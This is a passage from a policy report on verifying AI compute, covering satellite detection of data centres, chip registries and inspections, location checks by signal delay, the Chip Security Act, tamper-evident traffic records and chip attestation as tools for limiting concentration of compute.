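Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The chips give off so much heat that a fairly small building needs cooling towers or large chillers, which usually appear only on much bigger buildings. A classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study, and it used open sources, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

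The table shows why facility size matters so much. The eight proposals include bans on training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The last two columns show how long each facility would take to reach those limits, assuming 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent and 40% utilisation.

| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
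|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3.5 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 35 hours | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | 2 weeks | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 5 months | 400 years |

To exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a violator would need either a site that satellites should detect or a very long time, but a site that looks like any other commercial building could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in two weeks. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, so a safety treaty would have to lower its limit over time, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks.

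Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. An earlier estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, but 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. All of these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide compute. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

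An agreement that limits shares of compute could tolerate missing some small hidden sites, whereas a ban on one dangerous training run could not. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has about 0.05% of the world total, and it would take 500 such sites to match what Google owned at the end of 2025. Even an actor who secretly held all of the roughly one million H100-equivalents unaccounted for would have only a fifth as much compute as Google. The undeclared chips would also shrink as a share of the total. If the world's compute keeps tripling each year, all the compute that existed when tracking began will make up a ninth of the total two years later. This reasoning would fail if better algorithms gave an actor with little compute a decisive advantage.

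### Registries and inspections

A chip registry is a list of serial numbers showing who owns each chip and, ideally, where it is. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, could set one up. BIS already receives export records, but they show how many chips a company has bought over time, not how many it has at a site today. Some foreign data centres with special import approval do have to keep inventories and report to BIS twice a year.

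A full chip registry would be the most direct way to see how much compute each owner holds. It would also make other checks more useful, because an inspector needs to know which chips should be in a building. But a registry contains only what people report, so an unreported chip would not show up as missing.

During an on-site inspection, inspectors compare serial numbers with the records and check that the equipment works. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of the chips on a list are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the owner has ten thousand chips or a million. If only 1% are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 for the same chance.

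Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive and expensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Inspections are not foolproof. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China in a scheme that allegedly included deceiving inspectors. BIS also has very few resources for inspections, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still not be enough. They would like accredited private auditors to do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet.

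Video inspections are cheaper, though AI-generated video makes them less trustworthy. Another option is to ask an owner to send in a particular chip within 24 to 48 hours, for example to an American embassy. This would test whether the chip was still in the right country without anyone visiting the data centre. It should not disrupt the owner much, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, the operator replaced about 0.45% a year.

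Avellar and Grunewald rate these return requests as highly effective too, but Tavenner reports that CSET's researchers concluded mail-in inspections were not secure enough. The researchers looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and location checks by signal delay met all four criteria. Neither assessment is conclusive, since Avellar and Grunewald's ratings are their own judgement and nobody has yet tried return requests for export control.

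Inspections can confirm that declared chips are where they should be, but they provide little information about undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned this in Iraq, where its inspectors concentrated on known facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country.

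### Checking location by signal delay

A chip's replies can show roughly where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. The server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, and have to go there and back:

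maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If the reply takes 3 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 300 kilometres away. A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip might be on another continent or nearby on a slow connection. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in an approved area, but it cannot locate a missing one.

The research institute IAPS helped develop the idea. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes delay checks as much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export controls. It recommends combining them with a registry, so that the verifier knows which chips should reply and from where. The cost would be small for the industry. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the servers.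 Developers have built a simple prototype for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own version.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up suspicious results, and warns that delay checks have serious limitations.

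Trusted servers can estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond, but only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so this check would not detect a theft during shipping. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that a capable adversary could defeat the delay check, and that the trusted servers would need protection.

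A correct location can also fail to show who is using a chip and for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This objection matters even more for concentration, where the main question is who controls the chips.

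### Auditing cloud providers

Audits of cloud providers come closer to answering that question. In the version that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the provider uses its allocation logs and billing records to calculate how much compute each customer has used:

compute used = peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

A customer that rented 10,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days at 40% utilisation, for example, would have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider would report these totals twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor. A provider that could not measure utilisation directly would have to estimate it from power use or assume a standard figure. Assuming 40% when the true figure was 60% would make the total a third too low.

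Such an audit would count compute against the company that uses it, so the work done on Colossus 1 would count against Anthropic, not xAI. Auditors would have to combine reports from several providers, because large developers rent from more than one. They would also need to know who owns each customer, since one person could control several seemingly separate companies. Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter identity checks for high-risk customers, which would cover their ownership structure and largest shareholders.

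These audits have two gaps that matter for concentration. They cover only rented compute, so they would miss the AI work that Google and Meta do on their own chips. They also produce one total for each customer, which does not show whether the customer was training a new model or running an old one, or who inside the company made that decision.

American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said a provision in the December defence bill would require the Commerce Department to introduce licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Licences would give the government a reason to demand usage records, but only from customers the rules covered.

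### The Chip Security Act

The same defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, the most advanced attempt to turn location checks into law. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the act in May 2025. It would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with security mechanisms and to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with them, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved an amended version in March 2026.

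The amended version leaves the choice of mechanism largely to the Commerce Department. The options include facility inspections, company declarations and location checks by signal delay, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These differ greatly in strength. A declaration costs almost nothing but depends on the company's honesty, while a delay check produces evidence beyond the company's own statements. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that any one of the permitted mechanisms would satisfy the law. Its effect would therefore depend heavily on what the department chose.

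Under the March text, the department would have up to a year after the law took effect to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, thinks this is far too slow and notes that the original bill had shorter deadlines. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. The department could act faster and require surprise visits, but the March text would not oblige it to.

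The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

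Foster supports the bill and is the only public source for the conversation, but his account fits with the H100 prototype and with Nvidia's public confirmation that it is developing location checks. The industry association is right that nobody has tested the method on millions of chips. That is a reason to expect problems during the rollout, but weak evidence that the method cannot work.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Beijing denounced the measures, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The bills gained momentum after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress about smuggling and a past relationship with a former executive whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. Tim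 Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

All three bills are in the House's final text of the defence bill, which a senior Republican released on 8 December. The other two would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and press American allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. The previous year, Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

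### Lawful owners

Locating chips does not limit how many a lawful owner may own. Google could register every chip it has, pass every inspection and still hold a quarter of the world's AI compute. The March text of the Chip Security Act applies only to chips exported to other countries or transferred within them, so it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most AI compute is.

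The Act could increase concentration between states. Smuggled chips narrow the gap between China and the United States, so stopping them would help preserve the American lead. Supporters of export controls want that, and may have good security reasons, but Aarne and Petrie's balance of power guarantees are meant to achieve the opposite.

The same tools could still support a limit on concentration if governments agreed on one. They would have to extend the registry to domestic chips, combine it with audits of who rents compute, and set a maximum share for each owner or user. Rival states would also need a way to check each other's registries. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how states would do this, who would run the system, and what would happen to an actor that broke the rules.

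## How could tamper-evident records show what the chips were used for?

A registry can show that a company keeps 100,000 chips in a particular building, but not whether the company used them last month to serve customers or to train a new model. The company's own logs would show this, but they contain trade secrets and customers' data, so the company will not want to hand them over. Outsiders also have little reason to trust logs that the company could have edited. Tamper-evident records address both problems. The company commits to a record of how it used the chips now, and reveals parts of it only if someone asks later.

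### Committing first and answering later

Suppose a company (the prover) trains a model in March and a regulator (the verifier) audits it in September.

1. In March the company computes a hash of its training record and sends the hash to the regulator. It keeps the record itself.
2. In September the regulator asks for the record.
3. The company produces it, and the regulator computes the hash again and compares it with the one from March.

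If the company has changed a single digit of the record since March, the hashes will not match. To hide the change, it would need a different record with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find one for a modern hash function. If it has deleted the record, it cannot answer, which also counts as a failure. The regulator did not need to see the record in March because the hash already committed the company to one version of it.

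Cryptographers call the March hash a commitment. A company with a long log can also include the hash of each entry in the next one. Altering or removing an old entry then changes every hash after it. The open-source project *Fides* uses such a chain for its audit log, so that a dishonest auditor cannot rewrite an earlier finding without detection.

As with a hash of a model's weights, a match shows only that nobody has altered the record since the company committed to it. The record could already have been false in March. To catch that, the verifier needs some independent evidence and a way to re-run part of the work to check whether it gives the recorded result.

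### Snapshots of a model in training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how to do this for AI training. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split its weights among many, and each chip's share changes with every step of training. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in software pauses the chip at random moments, copies its share of the weights to the prover's storage and records a hash of the copy. If the moments were predictable, the prover could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

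The prover also keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. At first the verifier receives only hashes of the transcript. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the weight hashes stored on them and ask which training run produced those weights. A chip's share of the weights can contain billions of numbers, so an unrelated run would be extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

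The verifier still has to check that the transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier chooses a few pairs of neighbouring saved copies. It starts from the earlier copy, trains on the recorded data and checks that the result is close to the later one:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

W is the recorded weights, W′ is the weights from the re-run, and ε is a small allowance for error, because hardware never repeats a long calculation perfectly. The re-run happens on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the verifier learns whether the transcript passed but does not see the data. The same cluster can then check the transcript against the agreed rules, such as a limit on total FLOP or on test scores.

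Large runs are the easiest to catch because they use so many chips. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days, if the world had ten million H100s. They would have to examine about 6,000 for a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, and 2.4 million for a limit of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the size of GPT-3's training run. These figures apply to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot from before a run crosses the limit is not evidence of a breach.

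Shavit presented this as an outline with unsolved problems. Researchers had already fooled early versions of the transcript check, and no version could yet withstand a determined state. If the prover committed to its training data before starting, it could not later invent data to fit a snapshot. But in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its data during training, so there may be nothing to commit to in advance. This problem matters more now than in 2023 because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning.

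The scheme also depends on security features that many chips already sold did not have. AI chips can also do other work, such as climate modelling, which Shavit had no reliable way to tell apart from training, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### Recording the traffic instead

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's cables without changing the chips. Network taps copy the traffic without interrupting it. The taps are part of a gateway on every link between the data centre and the outside world, so prompts, instructions and new data must enter through it, and answers and finished models must leave through it.

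The gateway would usually sit just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming internet traffic, so it would hash readable data. If the site also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway would hash the encrypted version, and the prover would keep the keys to decrypt it during an audit.

The gateway computes one hash for each group of network packets. Suppose the parties agree on groups of 150 packets, each packet carries one token of an answer, and the model answers two prompts with 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. The prover records in an index which answers each hash covers, so if the verifier later challenges the first hash, the prover knows to retrieve both prompts and both answers.

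The verifier holds only the hashes and the time each one arrived. The prover has to keep all the other data for as long as it wants to be able to prove its compliance.

Hashing packets in larger groups leaves fewer hashes to store but more work to repeat for each challenge. A single hash for a month of traffic would take a month of computing to check. If the groups are very small, however, the verifier could guess their contents. A language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier with a hash of one token in a standard wrapper could hash every possibility and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing more packets together.

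The records would take up a lot of space, but storing them would cost little compared with the site itself. For a site with 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, or 45,000 hard drives. The drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site. This figure excludes the servers to run the drives and any backup copies. The estimate assumes that every token travels in its own packet with 200 bytes of overhead, so more efficient storage could reduce the total by several orders of magnitude.

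### How each side watches the other's devices

The gateway creates a problem of trust. The verifier has to be sure that the hashes are correct, so it relies on its own hashing device. Because that device reads the prover's confidential traffic, the prover will want proof that the device sends out only hashes.

A passive optical splitter lets the prover check what the device sends to the verifier. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two optical fibres so that light entering one leaves through both. The splitter contains no chip or software, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. Placed on the cable that carries the hashes to the verifier, it gives the prover an exact copy of everything the device sends. The prover already has the original traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and would notice anything extra.

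Before the hashes leave the building, they also pass through a relay that belongs to the prover. The relay sends them on at a steady pace so that nothing else gets through with them. Because the relay could alter the hashes, a second splitter placed after it sends a copy of its output back to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent.

The gateway also overwrites parts of the traffic where someone could hide a message, using random numbers that neither side has chosen. To generate each one, both sides commit to a number, then reveal their numbers and combine them. The commitments prevent either side from picking its number after seeing the other's.

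With this arrangement, the two sides only have to agree on the glass components and the cable layout. They do not need to agree on a processor that both trust, which rival states may never manage to do.

### Replaying a challenged record

Hashing the traffic makes later changes to the record detectable, but someone still has to check that the traffic came from the work the prover declared. Cankaya and colleagues leave this check to a separate, secure facility. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the facility might work. It would be inside the prover's site but cut off from every other network, so that confidential data never has to leave the building. It would have at least three small clusters from different suppliers, including one trusted by the prover, one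 by the verifier and one by a third party.

1. The verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them in through a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the matching traffic, its index entries and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.
3. Each cluster checks that the traffic matches the hashes.
4. Each cluster runs the declared model on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output.
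5. Each cluster checks the work against the agreed rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
6. The clusters compare their conclusions, and a short result goes to both sides only if they agree.

In the fourth step, a simple, well-protected computer sends the input to a faster machine that does the heavy calculation. It sends the input without the answer the prover recorded, so the faster machine could not copy that answer even if someone had tampered with it.

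A challenge can fail in different ways. If the prover cannot produce traffic that matches the hash, it fails outright. If the traffic matches but the re-run gives a different output, the prover may have lied or there may have been a fault. If the clusters disagree with each other, the challenge gives no result and the parties investigate. Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve, partly because that is a political question. But it has to be able to distinguish a faulty chip from cheating. Otherwise, one side could blame every failure on a fault, or the other could refuse to accept that any fault was real.

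Zero-knowledge proofs, which let anyone check that a calculation was correct without seeing the private data behind it, might eventually replace the secure facility. One system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day, a useful sample even for a site with 200,000 chips. But today's leading models are probably much larger, and Cankaya expects a model 100 times the size to need about ten times as much computation per proof. These proofs also do not yet reproduce exactly how AI chips round numbers.

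### How many challenges are enough?

A large data centre handles billions of requests a day, and the verifier can only replay a few of them. Random sampling makes this workable. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier challenges k records at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 0.1% of the records are false, so p is 0.001. Each challenge then has a 99.9% chance of landing on a true record, and the chance that all 3,200 challenges do is 0.999^3200, or about 4%. The verifier therefore has a 96% chance of catching the prover. That chance falls to 63% with 1,000 challenges and to less than 10% with 100.

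| Challenges | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,200 | over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

As with random inspections of chips, the number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the site. The verifier can also spread the challenges out, since about 107 a day for a month work as well as 3,200 at once if the cheating continues.

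For a limit on concentration, 0.1% is very little, since at a site with 100,000 H100s it is roughly the work of 100 chips. However, the formula depends only on the share of records that are false, not on how important they are. A prover that lied about one record in a million would almost certainly escape detection in 3,200 challenges, and that one record could be the release of a model's weights.

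The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it picks. If replay exposed only half of them, the chance of catching the prover with 3,200 challenges would fall from 96% to 80%. Hardware errors could also cause false alarms. If one replay in 10,000 failed for this reason, 3,200 challenges would produce at least one false alarm 27% of the time.

### What could go wrong

Exact replay is difficult because computers round decimal numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. Cankaya argues that a prover who logs these details can make the calculation repeatable to the last bit, and has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model. The replay program is an early version that has not been tuned for speed. DeepSeek has published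 software that makes a much larger model's results repeatable, apparently with little loss of performance, so the problem looks solvable for models that answer requests.

Until replay is exact, the verifier has to accept small differences, and a prover could hide information in them to get it past the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining gap in their design.

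Training is harder to record than answering requests because the chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data with each other, and none of it has to leave the site. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the edge of the site would add less than 0.01% to the cost of the data centre, and that taps inside it would add between 0.2% and 1.5%. The inner taps would probably have to record random samples because there is too much traffic to capture it all.

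With taps only at the edge, a prover could run a secret job as long as the results stayed inside. To detect it, the verifier would have to notice that some of the chips' time was unaccounted for. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier re-runs some of the recorded work, and the two sides work out how many chip-hours remain unexplained. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If 2% of them were unexplained, the prover could have used them for a training run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation. That would exceed a strict safety limit, but it is less than half a percent of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

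This scheme depends on people watching the building, because one cable that bypasses the gateway would defeat it, and a radio link might too. Cankaya proposes using guards, cameras and sensors to monitor who enters, which machines they touch and whether the servers give off unusual signals. The gateway also records nothing at undeclared sites, so inspectors would still have to search for hidden chips.

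Nobody has yet demonstrated a full-scale gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of theirs in ordinary software, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, mostly from parts already on sale. The German stock exchange uses 60 similar devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a fast device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. But each of these devices has a single owner whom everyone involved trusts. The new part of the design, in which two hostile parties watch each other's equipment, still needs a serious attempt to break it.

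The hardware company Amodo has built a related prototype that limits how much data can pass in and out of a small group of chips, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. A low enough limit would let the chips answer requests but stop them from joining a large training run. Fides has software for hashing, signing and spot-checking records. In its demonstration, a device ran one training step hidden among ordinary requests, and the checks caught it in the third of 15 rounds. The activity was simulated, so the demonstration tested the arithmetic more than whether the approach works in practice.

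### What the records would show about concentration

Tamper-evident records could fill two gaps in audits of cloud providers. They would cover Google's own data centres as easily as rented ones, and could show how much of a company's compute went into training and how much into running finished models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute and its split between these uses among the things that can be verified now or soon. The board, which does not speak for the UN, suggests starting with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails, because sophisticated checks inside the chips would take a few years.

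Cankaya thinks a safety treaty would need a record of every piece of work, because totals reveal little about what a model is for. A limit on shares of compute could work with less detailed records. The verifier would still need to replay samples to trust the totals, but it would have less reason to examine what people asked the models to do.

More detailed records would make exclusive access harder to hide. Cankaya imagines states agreeing on rules that would, among other things, require developers to commit every saved version of a model to at least one independent body and to get approval before using a model, even if only inside the company. The other parties would then know that an unreleased model existed, so a leader that had agreed to share its best model could not hold it back so easily.

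The gateway would record requests from a company's offices, because they come from outside the data centre. It would record much less if AI systems were doing research and instructing each other inside the data centre. This internal research is the activity most likely to widen a company's lead, and a verifier with taps only at the edge of the data centre might learn little more than that many chips were in use.

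None of these designs identifies the person behind a request. Cankaya's working paper assumes, as the worst case, that a government and all its companies work together as a single prover. That is a sensible precaution between rival states, but it leaves out differences that matter for concentration inside a country, such as whether a research team or a chief executive acting alone gave the order.

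A company's internal logs might show some of what its chips were used for, including which account used which model, with how many chips, and whether the safeguards were on. If the company sent an outside body hashes of its logs as it wrote them, an executive could not have entries changed without detection once an investigation began. The board or a regulator could ask to see a few entries at a time and check them against the hashes, without reading everyone's work.

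These logs would be weaker evidence than the traffic records. Replay can confirm that a model gave a certain answer, but not who asked the question. An executive could use someone else's account, or order the staff who run the logging system to leave out entries before anyone hashed the log. An outside body would notice the omission only if it had another record to compare with the log, such as the gateway's hashes or a count of chip-hours.

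Shavit is unusual in this literature for mentioning corporate power directly, arguing that the public should worry about companies that hold many chips without meaningful oversight. But Shavit's scheme, like Cankaya's, needs the prover's continuing consent and assumes the prover wants to look compliant. A leader ready to seize power openly could unplug the gateway. The verifier would know at once that something was wrong, because the hashes would stop arriving, but it would need another way to stop the chips.

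## What can a chip prove about its own work, and what can it refuse to run?

A gateway on a data centre's cables can record what the chips do, but it cannot stop them. Other designs put the check inside each AI chip or right beside it. Such a chip could sign statements about the software it runs and the number of operations it performs. It could also be built to run only with permission, and that restriction would remain after a leader had thrown out the inspectors. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips that sign statements about their software. Chips that count their operations for a regulator, or that run only with permission, exist mainly as designs.

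### How attestation works

Attestation is already common in cloud computing, where customers run software on machines they do not control. A bank that rents servers, for example, may want proof that the cloud company cannot read its records. Many processors therefore contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that keeps data from the machine's operator and can attest to the code it runs. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have designed private AI services around the idea, according to Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a review written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In outline, the process has six steps:

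1. At the factory, the manufacturer seals a secret key in the chip, where software cannot read it. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. Each time the machine starts, it hashes each piece of start-up software before running it and adds the hash to a running record. Engineers call this measured boot.
3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
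4. The chip writes a report containing the random number, the start-up record and the versions of its built-in software, and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature, traces the certificate back to the manufacturer, confirms the random number and compares the start-up record with the one that approved software would produce.
6. If everything matches, the verifier releases whatever the machine needs to begin work, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

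The running record works like the hash chain in a tamper-evident log:

new record = hash of (old record + hash of the next piece of software)

Changing any piece of software, or the order in which the pieces load, therefore changes the final value. The random number proves that the report is new, because an older report could not contain it.

Nvidia's chips already reject firmware, their built-in software, if it lacks Nvidia's signature. This check is part of a process called "secure boot", described in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Several of the licensing proposals would extend it to the chip's ordinary work.

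The protection reduces speed only slightly. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* compares the performance of a 397-billion-parameter open-weight model with the protection on and off. Output per chip was between 1% and 7.5% lower with it on, depending on the length of the requests and how many the system handled at once. Attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it does not delay individual requests.

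### What an attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip started a particular piece of software, but not that the software follows the rules. To check that, an auditor would have to read the source code and confirm that it produces a program with the attested hash. Confirming the match is often difficult because two builds of the same code can differ slightly. The start-up record may also leave out settings that change how the program behaves. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, it identified such omissions as an important source of weaknesses. A program that was sound at start-up can also change while it runs.

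An attestation also covers only one workload, and the same machine may be running others. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second, where every attestation looks correct but 1% of the compute is used for something else. That 1% would reach 10^24 FLOP, a strict limit in one proposed safety treaty, in a little under four months. Diverting 1% would hardly matter for a limit on shares of compute, but it would matter for a rule against running a model without its safeguards, because one person might need only a few chips to do that.

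Even so, attestation could make it harder to leave entries out of a company's internal logs. If the machines had to attest to running software that records every request before answering it, staff who wanted to omit a request would have to run different software, and its hash would not match. Gloria Z proposes building access controls and audit logs into attested software, and notes that the method could also check whether a government was misusing AI for surveillance. The method would work only if every chip in the building had to attest and someone outside the company checked the reports.

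Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken commercial attestation, including that of Nvidia's GPUs, SecurityWeek reports. Intel and AMD, whose processors Nvidia's system relies on, consider such attacks outside what their products should resist. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel confirmed this position, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports AMD's announcement that it planned no fix. Nvidia's white paper also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its system should resist.

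That exclusion is reasonable for the bank, since the cloud company guards the building and has a reputation to protect. It is a much bigger problem when the verifier is checking the company that owns the building. Commercial attestation is therefore useful evidence about owners who would not risk being caught tampering with their own machines, but weak evidence about a state or leader willing to take that risk.

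### How many chips can one attestation cover?

The largest training runs use many thousands of chips, but early versions of Nvidia's protected mode worked on only one GPU at a time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms, states that this limit still applies. That claim comes from a 2024 report and was out of date when the paper appeared in April 2026.

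Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, updated in August 2025, describes two modes in which one protected machine can use several GPUs. On the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, it can use eight, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. On the newer Blackwell generation, it can use up to eight with encrypted traffic. This encryption became available after the chips did. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Nvidia first promised it for a future software release, and a user later confirmed that it worked on eight B200s. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, as extending the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

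This makes attestation more practical for finished models, since a small group of chips can serve one. It helps much less with training. A run on 100,000 chips would involve 12,500 groups of eight, or about 1,400 racks, and someone would have to combine their reports into one reliable statement about the run. Ansari's broader conclusion that trusted execution environments suit small, well-defined checks better than frontier training therefore still holds after the correction.

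### A second processor beside the chip

Commercial attestation relies on a complex chip whose design is secret and whose makers prioritized speed. A flexHEG would move attestation to a smaller device that outsiders could inspect. In *Part II* of their flexHEG report, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the device's two main components, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip, checks its activity against the agreed rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. The chip's owner can show the certificate to a regulator without revealing the model or the data. Because the guarantee processor is small and does not have to compete on speed, its designers could publish the whole design. Each side could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen devices. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from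 different manufacturers and following the majority.

The guarantee processor could catch false reports by repeating some of the chip's arithmetic. A Blackwell chip has 192 similar calculating units. A guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power could keep up with one of them, which would let it check a random sample of the work.

The secure enclosure protects the device from physical interference, and how strong it must be depends on whether the device is used for verification or enforcement. Verification needs only a tamper-evident enclosure, like the seal on a medicine bottle. An owner could break it, but not across thousands of chips without inspectors noticing. Enforcement needs a stronger enclosure, because an owner who openly breaks the rules will not care about leaving evidence. The enclosure would have to detect the intrusion and permanently disable the chip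 before the owner could bypass the guarantee processor.

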